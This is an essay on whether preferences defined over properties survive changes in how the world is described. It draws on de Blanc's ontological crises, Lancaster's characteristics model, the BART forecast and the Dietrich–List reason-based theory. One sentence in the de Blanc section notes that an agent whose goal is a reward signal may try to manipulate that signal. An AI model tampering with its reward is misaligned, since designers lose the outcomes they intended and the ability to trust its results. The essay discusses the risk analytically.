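# Property-based and reason-based preferences: do values defined over features survive a change in how the world is described?

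## Why values can depend on how the world is described

Property-based theories of preference explain what an agent wants by the properties of things. For example, someone might prefer one flat to another because it is quieter, cheaper or closer to work. In reason-based versions, those properties are the agent's reasons. Standard decision theory, the formal study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires, starts instead with a list of alternatives (outcomes, goods or whole possible worlds) and a ranking of them, and leaves open why the agent ranks them that way. This difference hardly matters for many purposes, but it becomes important when the list changes. A person or machine that learns to describe the world in new terms may find that its old ranking is about items that no longer appear in its description.

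### What a ranking of a fixed list leaves out

A preference order ranks alternatives by one relation, "at least as good as", which must be complete and transitive. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two alternatives. Transitivity means that if C is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A, then C is at least as good as A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who ranks three holiday destinations, from worst to best, as Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. A utility function represents such an order by giving better alternatives higher numbers. If only the order matters, 0, 1 and 2 work as well as 0, 1 and 500. To measure how much better one destination is than another, decision theorists use lotteries. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff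 and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

Now a friend mentions Dubrovnik. It could go above Cardiff, below Amsterdam, into either gap, or level with any of the three, and each of these seven positions gives a complete and transitive order. The utilities 0, 3/4 and 1 are also compatible with any utility for Dubrovnik. The traveller may well have a view about Dubrovnik, since she likes the sea and hates crowds, but her ranking of the other three cities doesn't include it.

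The same holds for the lists that decision theorists use to represent uncertainty. A state space is a fixed list of mutually exclusive, fully specified ways the world could be. In Leonard Savage's theory of 1954, the best-known account of choice under uncertainty, an act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state, and its expected utility is

$$U(f)=\sum_i u(f(s_i))\,P(s_i),$$

the utility of each outcome weighted by the probability of the state that leads to it. Take a walk without an umbrella, with two states, "rain" and "no rain", and the outcomes "miserable wet stroll" and "very comfortable stroll". If the walker discovers that "no rain" covers both sunshine and hail, "very comfortable stroll" is the wrong outcome for part of that state, and $u$ may have no value for the right one.

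In this literature, an ontology is the set of objects, states and properties an agent uses to describe the world. A re-description replaces one ontology with another while the world stays the same. Whether an agent's existing preferences determine what it will prefer after a re-description depends on the kind of gap the re-description leaves in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes gaps with exactly one resolution, typically because the agent has a preference it has yet to work out, from gaps with several possible resolutions, where what the agent will come to prefer is undetermined.

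### De Blanc's translation method

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, stated the problem precisely for artificial agents. He imagines an agent that has been taught classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Its programmers then give it a quantum ontology, which may not refer to atoms. The agent is now in an ontological crisis because its goal is defined in an ontology it no longer uses.

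One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal over the agent's own percepts, which stay the same whatever the agent believes lies behind them. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, works this way and maximises the values in a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the builders care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a formal study of agents who revise their causal models, still treats it as perhaps reasonable to assume that an agent can always determine her own utility, though its results do not need this assumption. Such an agent never loses its goal, but only because it can observe the goal directly.

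De Blanc works with finite state models, in which the world is always in one of finitely many hidden states. The agent sends out a motor symbol (an action), and the world moves to a next state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state. The new state then produces a sensor symbol, also with some probability, which the agent receives. A model with $n$ states consists of one $n \times n$ matrix $T^x$ of transition probabilities for each action $x$, and one matrix $A$ with the probability of each sensor symbol in each state. The agent has a utility function $U$ over the states of its old model $O_0$, and it now believes a new model $O_1$.

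His method runs backwards, from the new states to the old ones. It values a new state as whatever old state corresponds to it. The correspondence $\varphi$ is stochastic, which means that it assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states, and the new utility is the old one averaged through that distribution:

$$U'(s)=\sum_{t\in O_0}\varphi(t\mid s)\,U(t).$$

A new state that corresponds half to an old state worth 10 and half to an old state worth 0 gets a utility of 5.

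Everything then turns on where $\varphi$ comes from. De Blanc requires that it depend only on the structure of the two models and never on the labels of their states. If the models are the same up to renaming, $\varphi$ should be the renaming, and if they are nearly the same, it should nearly be one. He adds a second map in the other direction, which he writes $\varphi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse, and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. To predict what action $x$ does in the new model, one can translate the new state into old terms, apply the old transition matrix and translate back. The result, $\varphi^{-1}T_0^x\varphi$, should be close to $T_1^x$. The sensor predictions should agree too, so $A_0\varphi$ should be close to $A_1$. For closeness he uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another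 and is zero when they coincide. The two maps are the ones that minimise

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\varphi^{-1}T_0^x\varphi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\varphi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\varphi T_1^x\varphi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\varphi^{-1}).$$

(De Blanc's displayed formula has an extra matrix in each sensor term. His prose leaves it out, and with it the matrix sizes do not match.)

In de Blanc's worked example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, it stays put if it walks into an end, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five squares. De Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing search ten times from random starting points. The best $\varphi$ it found maps the new ends to the old ends and their neighbours to the old neighbours, all with near-certainty. The new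 middle square has no counterpart, so it maps to the second old square with probability 0.503 and to the third with probability 0.496. The translated utility is 1 at the new right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

De Blanc adds that a round trip through both maps nearly recovers the starting point, but this overstates the result for the middle square, which by his own figures returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276. The goal is also easy to translate, because the agent can observe when it has reached it. Only one old state produces the "right end" reading, so the sensor terms alone are enough to match the new right end to that state and to keep the other squares from matching it. A goal of standing on the second square from the left would be harder to translate, since that square looks just like its neighbour. The same map would treat being on the middle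 square as achieving about half of that goal. Perhaps the agent should be half satisfied there, but the structure of the corridor gives no reason to think so.

The method makes several assumptions, many of which de Blanc acknowledges, including that the models are finite, the sensors and motors never change, and the time steps are of equal size. He calls the method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large ontologies. It also assumes that the two models resemble each other because both resemble the same reality, an assumption that is least safe in cases like the move from atoms to quantum states. In the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought the search for specific algorithms was at least highly premature, given how many hard philosophical problems the choice of ontology involves. Another asked why the method should use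 the Kullback–Leibler divergence as its measure, since it is not symmetric.

The assumption that matters most here, though, is that the utility function plays no part in the choice of $\varphi$. If two new states behave alike, the method treats them alike, however much the agent would care about the difference. In an example from a later forum critique, an agent wants to get as far as possible along a line of ten positions, then learns that there are a hundred positions, ten for each old one. If each block of ten maps to its old position, utility rises only from one block to the next, so the agent has no reason to go on from position 90 to position 99. A commenter pointed out that a stochastic map can smooth these jumps. Whether it does so depends on how the positions behave, not on the agent's wish to reach the end.

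### An agent that never gives up its ontology

A more basic objection came up in forum discussion of these crises. The agent people usually imagine has a prior (its initial probabilities over hypotheses) and a utility function, both stated in one ontology. Learning shifts probability among the hypotheses already in the prior and never adds one in different terms, so the agent cannot abandon its ontology. It will either become more and more confused or, if its prior is expressive enough, model the new observations in the old terms. Either way, its utility function applies as before. De Blanc's crisis arises only for an agent that explicitly moves from one ontology to another.

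This seems right as a claim about whether the utility function stays defined. But for the agent to keep pursuing what its designers wanted, its prior must contain an accurate hypothesis that also represents the valued thing in the terms the utility function uses. The corridor can meet this condition. If the agent's prior covers corridors of every length, with "right end" defined for each, the agent just learns that there are five squares.

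Values are much harder to preserve when the description of physics changes. The article *ontology identification* imagines an agent whose hypotheses are all classical universes, of the sort physicists described around 1900, and places it in our universe. Some classical universe might still fit its observations, such as one in which a vast computer simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's sensors. The agent's utility function would then be about the atoms of that imaginary computer. The commenter who raised the objection made a similar concession: a utility function that human designers wrote may no longer correspond to reality as they intended.

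The reply also applies less well to systems that build their ontology as they go. The agent in *OPINE-World* (2026), built for a set of interactive puzzles called ARC-AGI-3, starts with a list of actions whose effects it does not know. It infers the objects, their types, properties and relations, and keeps a list of candidate goals. Its designers had no original vocabulary in which they could have fully specified a goal.

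### Values attached to properties

The property-based proposal is that values attach to properties and not to states. If the traveller's ranking was really about sea and crowds, she can rank Dubrovnik as soon as she knows how it does on both. The economist Kelvin Lancaster built a theory of consumer demand on this idea in 1966, with people wanting goods for their characteristics. Dietrich and List (2013), in *Where do preferences come from?*, base an agent's preferences on the properties that motivate the agent, with one stable weighing relation that ranks combinations of them. In machine learning the usual word is "features". Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that a person values a course of events $\xi$ by adding up its features:

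$$G(\xi)=\sum_{\omega}\lambda(\xi)(\omega)\,R(\omega).$$

Here $\lambda(\xi)(\omega)$ is the extent to which feature $\omega$ is present, and $R(\omega)$ is how much the person likes it. (They call the map $\lambda$ the person's "ontology", a narrower use of the word than the one above.)

Compared with de Blanc's method, the property-based proposal is attractive because the weights $R$ can stay the same when the world model changes, and only $\lambda$ needs replacing. But someone still has to supply the new $\lambda$, which must identify quiet, welfare, or temperature in a world that the agent now describes quite differently. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, describes this burden for the view that utility is a function of physical configurations. If the universe is made of quarks and utility depends on beauty, the utility function has to contain a beauty-detector.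 He prefers to let an agent assign value directly to events, with tables and chairs on an equal footing with quarks. A review published with his essay agrees that it is more natural to state preferences in high-level concepts, but objects that he offers at best a hint of a solution, since he does not say in what language the agent constructs its propositions. The property-based proposal also needs an answer to this question.

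How much values depend on the description varies with what has changed. For example, someone shopping for a rain jacket may care about its weight, its price and whether it is waterproof.

- **New item.** She finds a brand that she has never seen, and the label gives its weight, its price and its waterproofing. The object is unfamiliar and its properties are not.
- **New property.** She learns that the coating on some jackets sheds harmful chemicals, something she had never considered. Her ranking of weight, price and waterproofing contains no entry for it.
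- **Changed property.** She learns that "waterproof" covers both jackets that survive a shower and jackets that keep out a day of heavy rain. The property she valued has split in two, and she has to decide which half she meant, or whether she meant both. A valued property can also prove to be ill-defined altogether, as "the movement of atoms" threatens to be for de Blanc's physicist.

Three tests apply to any method for carrying her preferences over to a new description of the world. Preservation requires that the old rankings stay the same. *Extension & Universality* (2015) proposes a version of this test for changes of ontology, in which an agent should want only those changes that, when projected back onto the old ontology, leave its optimal choices unchanged. Coverage requires that the new cases be ranked. Fidelity requires that their ranking be the one the agent's values support.

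A method can satisfy preservation and coverage and still be worthless. The rule "put every unfamiliar jacket last" satisfies both, because it keeps the old order and ranks everything new. The staircase utility satisfies both equally well, yet it leaves the agent at position 90. Preservation can also conflict with fidelity, since a shopper who learns about the coating may have good reason to reverse a ranking she was happy with before.

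Fidelity is also the hardest of the three to check, because the check requires an independent idea of what the agent's values support. Most examples of ontological crises have a resolution that looks fairly obvious from outside, but *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, describes a crisis of the writer's own that he does not know how he would want resolved. He may just not have thought it through yet. But if his values leave several resolutions open, no method could pass the test by finding the right ranking, because his values do not yet contain one.

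## Preferences over characteristics of goods

Economists have long faced a version of this problem because new goods keep coming on sale. In *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1966), Lancaster complained that the standard theory of demand could not handle new goods. That theory gives a consumer a utility function with one argument for each good, so each new good means replacing a function of $n$ arguments with one of $n+1$. Economists cannot use even a complete map of her preferences over the old $n$ goods to infer anything about the new one. Lancaster instead made utility a function of the characteristics of goods. Terence Gorman had worked out much the same model in a 1956 paper on the egg market, which he did not publish until 1980.

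### Lancaster's model

In the full model, a consumer carries out activities, such as cooking a meal. The vector $y$ lists how much of each activity she does, a matrix $A$ gives the goods $x$ that the activities use up, and a matrix $B$ gives the characteristics $z$ that they produce:

$$x=Ay,\qquad z=By.$$

With prices $p$ and income $k$, she chooses the activities that maximise $U(z)$ subject to $px\le k$. Activities matter when goods are used together. A meal and a group of friends may provide more as a dinner party than separately, and the dinner party can have its own column in $B$. Most later work leaves activities out and lets each good produce its characteristics by itself, so that $z=Bx$ and each column of $B$ lists the characteristics in one unit of a good.

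Lancaster assumes that $B$ is linear, so two loaves give twice as much of each characteristic as one, and amounts from different goods add up. He also assumes that $B$ is fixed and objective, so all consumers face the same $B$ and differ only in $U$.

One of his examples is a red Chevrolet and a grey one. A theory that defines preferences over goods can treat the two cars as one good, but then it leaves out the buyer's choice of colour. It can also treat them as two goods, but then it doesn't explain why they are closer substitutes than a Chevrolet and a loaf of bread. Defining preferences over characteristics explains this, because the two cars have the same entries in $B$ for everything except colour.

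### A new good and a new characteristic

Suppose a shopper cares about two characteristics of food, energy and protein. A unit of bread gives 2 of energy and 1 of protein, and a unit of beans gives 1 and 3. Both cost the same, she can afford two units altogether, and her utility is total energy times total protein. If she buys $b$ units of bread and $2-b$ of beans, her utility is

$$U=(2+b)(6-2b).$$

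The score is highest at $b=1/2$. Half a unit of bread and one and a half units of beans give her 2.5 units of energy and 5 of protein, for a score of 12.5.

A shop starts selling a lentil loaf that gives 2 of each at the same price. Two loaves give 4 of each and score 16, and no mixture with bread or beans scores higher. The model predicts that she will switch to lentil loaves, even though we have no data on her opinion of them.

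This works because one loaf has exactly the energy and protein of 0.8 units of bread and 0.4 of beans, which together cost as much as 1.2 loaves. A complete map of her preferences over bread and beans would therefore have been enough to rank the loaf, provided that someone knew its energy and protein content and that she cared about nothing else. Lancaster's complaint is true here only of a map without $B$. The exact form of $U$ hardly matters, because anyone who buys both bread and beans, and always wants more of both characteristics, can do better by replacing some of each with loaves.

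The form of $U$ matters much more for an oatcake that gives 4 of energy and 1 of protein. Among the old foods, bread has the highest ratio of energy to protein, at two to one, so no mixture of bread and beans matches the oatcake. The formula above gives two oatcakes a score of $8\times2=16$. Suppose a second shopper has no use for energy beyond twice her protein, so her utility is protein times energy up to that limit. She ranks every combination of bread and beans exactly as the first shopper does, because none of them exceeds the limit, but two oatcakes score only $2\times4=8$ for her. A shopper's preferences over bread and beans therefore don't determine which formula is right, even when she knows both characteristics well.

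Now suppose that the new item is a bar that gives 2 of energy, 2 of protein and 1 of caffeine. Bread and beans contain no caffeine, so every function of the form

$$U=z_1z_2+k\,z_3$$

agrees with all of her old preferences, whatever the value of $k$. Two bars score $16+2k$. With $k=1$ they beat her old basket easily, and with $k=-3$ they score 10 and lose to it. Economists have to replace a function of two arguments with a function of three, and a complete map of her preferences over the two old characteristics tells them nothing about the third. This is Lancaster's complaint again, with "characteristic" in place of "good". Leaving caffeine out of $B$ doesn't avoid the problem, since that amounts to assuming that $k$ is zero.

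### Prices of characteristics

Market prices might seem an easy source for the missing values. Economists often use hedonic regressions to estimate an implicit price for each characteristic of a product from the prices and characteristics of its different varieties. Triplett (1976), in *Consumer Demand and Characteristics of Consumption Goods*, compares this to a shop that sells only preloaded carts, each with a single price. The regression estimates what the individual groceries would have cost on the shelf. If bread and beans cost 1 each, the implicit prices are 0.4 for a unit of energy and 0.2 for a unit of protein, so the contents of the lentil loaf are worth 1.2, which is the discount again.

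Triplett warns that such a regression estimates the constraint consumers face, not what they want, and nobody can work out a consumer's preferences from her budget alone. At the basket she chooses, the shopper's own trade-off does match the price ratio, so she would give up 2 of protein for 1 of energy. But a bean-lover facing the same prices would reach the same ratio at a quite different basket, and economists couldn't tell from prices how either of them would feel about an oatcake. They would need to observe choices. Triplett also calls the connection between hedonic work and Lancaster's theory only partly developed, and complains that the two groups of researchers largely worked separately after their opening pages.

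### The BART forecast

The best-known test of a characteristics model on something new concerns the Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) rail system, which opened in the San Francisco area in the early 1970s. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, recalls that transport planners at the time relied on gravity models, in which traffic between two zones rises with their size and falls with the travel time between them. Getting a useful answer about a new railway from such a model was very hard. McFadden instead modelled individual commuters, who choose between ways of travelling that differ in cost and in walking and waiting times.

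Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, describes a version of the model in detail. It is a multinomial logit, in which the probability that person $n$ chooses option $i$ is

$$P_n(i)=\frac{e^{V_{ni}}}{\sum_j e^{V_{nj}}},$$

where $V_{ni}$ is a weighted sum of the option's attributes, together with facts about the person such as how many drivers and cars the household has. Train estimated the weights from 771 workers surveyed before BART was running, who could drive alone, share a car, walk to a bus or drive to a bus. A minute of walking turned out to count as much as 2.43 minutes' pay, and a minute on the bus as much as 0.91.

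To predict BART's share, he gave the trains their own travel times and costs and kept the old weights. The model also has a constant for each option, which captures the effect of any attributes not listed. Nobody had taken the new train yet, so its constant couldn't be estimated, and Train used the bus constants instead. For someone who walked to the station, he assumed that the unlisted attributes of a train mattered exactly as much as those of a bus. In the shopping example, this would mean assuming that the new food has no caffeine.

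McFadden reports that the model predicted BART would carry 6.3% of journeys to work, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. ACCESS Magazine (2016) reports a similar shortfall from the forecast for total ridership, with BART expecting 258,500 riders in 1975 and getting 131,400.

Train's fuller results are much less favourable. The table gives percentage shares of journeys to work, first for all the options and then excluding walking to BART from the predictions and the four people who chose it from the sample.

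| | Predicted | Observed | Predicted, no walking to BART | Observed, no walking to BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Sharing a car | 21.0 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Bus | 13.6 | 12.1 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| BART, reached by car or bus | 4.8 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5 | 0.6 | – | – |

With every option included, the model predicted a 12.3% share for BART, and the observed share was 6.8%. Its prediction for people who walked to the station was wrong by a factor of twelve. McFadden's published shares match the right-hand columns in every row, so the famous 6.3% appears to be the model's prediction after Train excluded the option it predicted worst. McFadden's article doesn't mention the exclusion, but he writes that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it overestimated both people's willingness to walk to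 public transport and how many would still use the bus.

The match to within a tenth of a point is partly luck. Four people made up 0.63% of the sample, so it contained about 635 people, and sampling error alone gives BART's share a standard error of roughly one percentage point. Train also made these predictions for commuters he sampled after BART had opened. The predictions are a good test of whether the old weights carry over, but a planner in 1972 would have had to guess at some of the inputs.

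Train considered two explanations for the errors in the forecasts for walkers. BART might have important attributes that no earlier way of travelling had, or people might value familiar attributes differently on a train. He tested the second explanation for time on board, time spent walking, waiting for the first train and waiting between trains, and found no significant differences from the bus. But when he estimated a new model from data collected after the opening, the constant for walking to BART was significantly below that for walking to a bus, which meant that something the model left out was putting people off. He also found that the walking times to buses in the later data were too short, which would explain why the right-hand columns still overpredict bus use. He called both conclusions tentative.

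This fits the bread-and-beans example well. The weights on familiar properties carried over to the new item, and the model failed where the item probably had properties that those weights did not cover. A later re-test, *Further evidence on the temporal stability of disaggregate travel demand models*, compared models estimated before and after BART opened and also found that the old coefficients transferred over time. Once updated for BART's presence, the old model predicted about as well as one estimated entirely on new data. As a remedy, McFadden recommends asking people what they would choose in carefully structured hypothetical cases, to learn how they perceive an innovative product. This is sensible, but it requires new preference data, which the lentil loaf example did not.

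### Red buses and blue buses

The logit model can handle a new option because of a property called independence from irrelevant alternatives. The ratio of any two choice probabilities,

$$\frac{P_n(i)}{P_n(j)}=e^{V_{ni}-V_{nj}},$$

depends only on those two options. A newcomer therefore takes the same proportion from each existing option, and the analyst doesn't need to know what it most resembles. Train says that without this property he could not have forecast demand for the enlarged set of options.

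The same property produces an absurd result when options are alike. Suppose a commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time. The bus company paints some of its buses blue, changing nothing else, and an analyst lists "blue bus" as a third option. All three options have the same $V$, so the model gives each a probability of one third, and predicted car use falls from a half to a third. Repainting buses should not affect car use, so the sensible prediction is a half for the car and a quarter for each colour of bus.

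Lancaster's model doesn't have this problem. The two buses have the same column in $B$, except perhaps for colour, so a second copy gives the commuter no new combination of characteristics. The problem arises in the logit model because it adds to $V$ a random term for what the analyst can't observe, and draws that term separately for each name on the list of options. Listing one bus under two names gives it two draws, and so two chances of having a higher utility than the car. The prediction therefore depends on how the analyst divides the world into options, even though the weights are on properties. A property-based theory was meant to remove this kind of dependence.

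The usual repair is to put similar options into a group, or nest, and let them share some of their random part. With a car and two identical buses of equal $V$, the probability of taking the car becomes

$$P(\text{car})=\frac{1}{1+2^{\lambda}}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, the buses share nothing and the answer is a third, as before. As $\lambda$ falls towards 0, they share everything and the answer approaches a half. The analyst has to decide which options belong together, however, and this is a judgement about which shared properties matter. (Splitting one attribute into two raises a related difficulty.)

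Train suspected that this had inflated his forecasts, since he had added three kinds of rail journey to two kinds of bus journey. He tried two models in which a commuter first chooses between driving alone, sharing a car and public transport, and then picks a particular bus or train. The original model had overpredicted public transport use by 37%, and the new models overpredicted it by 35% and 22%. Similarity between the options may have caused some of the error, but most of it remained in both new models.

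Another repair lets the weights vary from person to person. Someone who hates driving will probably switch from a red bus to a blue one sooner than to a car, so options with similar characteristics compete for the same people. This model, called a random-coefficients or mixed logit, has become a standard tool for estimating demand and makes substitution between options far more realistic. But as long as each option keeps a separate random part, listing the same option twice still slightly raises its total predicted share.

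### Vegetables and milk

BART was a single new option. Other researchers have asked whether characteristics explain what people buy from a familiar range of goods. This is an easier task, because anyone who can observe the purchases could record people's preferences over the goods directly.

One of the most thorough tests of Lancaster's model produced unfavourable results. In *Empirical test of the Lancaster characteristics model* (1984), Wierenga studied 300 Dutch housewives in a simulated shop, where each had 15 guilders to spend on a week's vegetables for a family of four, choosing from fifteen kinds. He had them rate the vegetables on sixteen scales and found three underlying dimensions, which he called distinction (festive and expensive), energy, and micro-components (vitamins and iron). He added each woman's judgement of whether a vegetable tasted good. He then estimated each woman's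 utility function from her choices between pairs of vegetables, using half of the sample to build the model and the other half to check it.

The model reproduced the women's preferences among single vegetables well, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 between a woman's actual preferences and the model's. It did badly at predicting whole baskets. With linear utility, it predicted that each woman would spend everything on the kind of vegetable with the most utility per guilder. A version in which she could have too much of a characteristic predicted about two kinds, but the women bought 8.49 kinds on average.

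This failure follows from the linearity of $B$. When characteristics add up, a consumer never needs to buy more kinds of goods than there are characteristics, because she can reach any affordable combination at least as cheaply with that many or fewer. The linear model also implies that nobody buys a vegetable if another gives more of every characteristic for the same money. Yet 114 of the 150 women in the first half of the sample bought cucumber, although most of the other vegetables beat it in this way, while 20 bought asparagus, which no other vegetable beat.

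When Wierenga added a taste for variety, the fit improved considerably, but the best version gave variety a weight of 0.75 and characteristics only 0.25. A much cruder rule, which assumed that each woman spent equal amounts on every vegetable she thought tasted good, did better still. Its predictions correlated 0.45 with the actual baskets, compared with 0.42 for the best version with characteristics and variety and 0.35 for Lancaster's model with linear utility.

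That result counts against the linear model, though perhaps less against properties in general. Wierenga points out that his dimensions had no natural zero, which the theory needs if quantities are to add up, and that he estimated utility from single vegetables and then applied it to a week's shopping. He also suggests that someone who buys vegetables every day may not worry about the vitamins in each one, expecting them to average out. Variety is also a property, but it belongs to the whole basket, so it can't appear in a list of what each vegetable contains. The crude rule also depends on whether a woman likes the taste of each vegetable, so it can't make a prediction about a sixteenth kind until she has tried it.

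In *Goods versus Characteristics*, Polisson (2011) asks whether any utility function of the right general kind would make a household's purchases its best affordable choice each month. His data cover a year of milk purchases by 5,648 British couples with children. The goods are whole, semi-skimmed and skimmed milk, and the characteristics are fat and "milkiness", which stands for everything that all milk has in common. A pint of whole milk contains 20.9 grams of fat, semi-skimmed 9.4 and skimmed 0.6.

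Preferences over the three milks could explain the purchases of 90.0% of households, while preferences over fat and milkiness could explain only 52.0%. The second figure could not have been higher, because any preferences over characteristics also produce preferences over goods. A household can fail to fit the characteristics model if it buys both whole and skimmed milk, because it could have got part of the same fat and milkiness from semi-skimmed for slightly less at the average prices in the data. Under a linear model, the purchase is therefore a mistake. But in a family with children, one person may drink the whole milk and another the skimmed, so the household total, which is all that $z=Bx$ records, may be the wrong thing to look at.

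A stricter theory deserves more credit for passing a test than a looser one, so Polisson scores each model by whether a household passes, minus the share of possible purchases that would have passed. The characteristics model scores 0.520 and the goods model 0.043, but most of this gap comes from the characteristics model ruling out purchases of all three milks at once. When he considers only the types of milk that each household actually bought, the scores are nearly the same, at 0.022 for the characteristics model and 0.029 for the goods model. He concludes that the better fit comes entirely from reducing three dimensions to two, and that another way of doing so might have worked just as well. The milk data therefore support the idea that preferences are simpler than a list of goods would suggest, but give no particular support to fat and milkiness as the properties behind them.

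A fairly obvious reply to the evidence against linearity is to drop the assumption. Lancaster's activities already allow goods to work together, and Polisson notes that his framework also covers technologies in which extra units of a good add less and less. But to rank a new food, an economist would then need to know how it combines with everything else in the basket, as well as what it contains.

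### Real and perceived characteristics

Lancaster's assumption that $B$ is objective drew early criticism. Wierenga reports that Nicosia, Ratchford, and Hauser and Simmie objected that Lancaster had ignored perception. People choose by the characteristics they believe a product has, and those beliefs may come from advertising or hearsay.

Wierenga compared the Dutch women's ratings of vegetables with official nutrition tables. Their beliefs about iron were fairly accurate. They rated vitamin C the most important nutrient, but their beliefs about which vegetables contained it were almost unrelated to the facts. They thought that vegetables rich in vitamin C were also rich in iron, with a correlation of 0.80 in their ratings, but the true correlation was −0.29. Wierenga's explanation is that people can't remember separate figures for each nutrient, so they store a single impression of whether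 a vegetable is healthy. The women still agreed with one another to a significant degree, and he found no subgroup by age, class or education that saw the vegetables in different terms. The perceived characteristics were therefore roughly common to everyone, as Lancaster had assumed, though they were often wrong.

Lancaster anticipated the objection in 1971. He wrote that if everyone believes snake oil has medical powers, economists should analyse behaviour as though it had them. This is a reasonable reply if the aim is prediction, and it fits Wierenga's finding that true nutrient contents predicted baskets no better than perceived ones. McFadden adds that perceptions have an especially strong effect on choices among unfamiliar alternatives, which is where a characteristics model would be most useful.

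But this reply makes a new food like the lentil loaf harder to rank. If $B$ records beliefs, the label is not enough, and an economist has to find out what shoppers will believe about the food. The ranking that predicts a shopper's choices can also differ from the one her values support. A woman who buys vegetables for their vitamin C, but is wrong about which ones contain it, would presumably want to be corrected. An economist can use her beliefs to predict her next purchase, but should start from the nutrition tables when advising her what to buy.

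### Characteristics from text and images

Researchers in all of these studies had to choose the characteristics, or at least the scales from which they came. More recently, researchers have tried to infer them instead. Magnolfi, McClure and Sorensen (2025), in *Triplet Embeddings for Demand Estimation*, asked people in an online survey which of two products was more like a third. They used the answers to compute an embedding, which places each product in a space with a few dimensions so that products people find similar lie close together. They used these positions in place of measured characteristics to estimate demand for breakfast cereals, and report a better fit and more plausible substitution between brands. The method resembles Wierenga's perceptual map and has the same drawback for new products, since people must first compare a new cereal with the old ones.

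In *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data*, Compiani, Morozov and Seiler (2025) replace the survey with product descriptions and photographs. They feed these to pre-trained neural networks and use the resulting embeddings as characteristics in a random-coefficients logit. In an experiment, this method predicted people's second choices (what they would pick if their favourite were unavailable) better than standard models that used listed attributes. They also found that text and images consistently helped to identify close substitutes across 40 product categories on Amazon.

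This is a considerable improvement for new items. Anything with a photograph and a description gets a position at once, so the column of $B$ that Lancaster needed for each new good takes almost no work to obtain. But second choices are a weaker test than BART was, because people choose among products whose competitors are already in the model's data. A new product might lie far from all of them, as the oatcake does from bread and beans, and applying the estimated weights to it would then be extrapolation.

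Sellers also write the descriptions and take the photographs, so the embeddings probably reflect how products appear more than what they are. This may well help predict sales, for the reason Lancaster gave about snake oil. It is less useful to a shopper who wants to know which jacket coatings shed harmful chemicals, since sellers are unlikely to mention that.

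## Preferences based on reasons: the Dietrich–List model

In Lancaster's model, a consumer always considers every characteristic in $B$. Real shoppers seem to notice only some of a product's properties, and they may notice different ones tomorrow. Dietrich and List allow for this. In their theory, an agent's preferences can reverse when her attention shifts, even if she has learned nothing new about the alternatives, but her underlying ranking of combinations of properties stays the same. If anything in her preferences carries over to an unfamiliar list of alternatives, it is probably this ranking.

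### The weighing relation

The model has a set $X$ of mutually exclusive alternatives and a set $\mathcal{P}$ of properties, each of which an alternative either has or lacks. The agent's motivational state at any time is the set $M$ of these properties that she focuses on. The collection $\mathcal{M}$ contains every motivational state that is psychologically possible for her. Dietrich and List leave it to psychology to explain which properties become salient and when. In one of their examples, a person who has had gallstones starts choosing food by whether it is healthy and stops caring whether it tastes rich.

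Let $M_x$ be the set of properties in $M$ that alternative $x$ has. The agent has one preference order $\succsim_M$ for each state. This family of orders is property-based if a single relation $\geq$ between combinations of properties produces all of them:

$$x\succsim_M y\iff M_x\geq M_y.$$

The relation $\geq$ is the weighing relation. To find out whether the agent prefers $x$ to $y$, we list the salient properties of each and check which list ranks higher. The properties on the two lists are her motivating reasons for the preference.

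The authors' main example has four cakes and two properties, sweet ($S$) and healthy ($H$). One cake has both properties, one is only healthy, one is only sweet, and one is neither. The agent may attend to both properties, to either one, or to none, and her weighing relation is

$$\{S,H\}>\{H\}>\{S\}>\varnothing.$$

This produces a different preference order in each of the four states.

| Motivational state | Ranking of the cakes (≻ better than, ∼ level with) |
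|---|---|
| $\{S,H\}$ | sweet and healthy ≻ only healthy ≻ only sweet ≻ neither |
| $\{S\}$ | sweet and healthy ∼ only sweet ≻ only healthy ∼ neither |
| $\{H\}$ | sweet and healthy ∼ only healthy ≻ only sweet ∼ neither |
| $\varnothing$ | all four level |

In the first state she prefers the cake that is only healthy to the one that is only sweet, and in the second she prefers the sweet one. She may have known all along which cakes were healthy, but in the second state that fact doesn't motivate her.

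Yes-or-no properties can also represent amounts, with one property for each amount. Dietrich and List use this in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. The properties have the form "player $i$ gets $m$", and the weighing relation ranks combinations of properties by the total of their amounts. A player who attends only to her own payoff prefers to defect, whatever the other player does. A player who attends to both payoffs prefers to cooperate, because cooperating raises the total from 3 to 4 if the other player cooperates and from 2 to 3 if not. These two kinds of player have the same weighing relation and differ only in which properties they attend to.

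### The axioms and theorems

A family of preference orders could in principle be quite disorderly, with unrelated rankings in different states. Three axioms restrict it.

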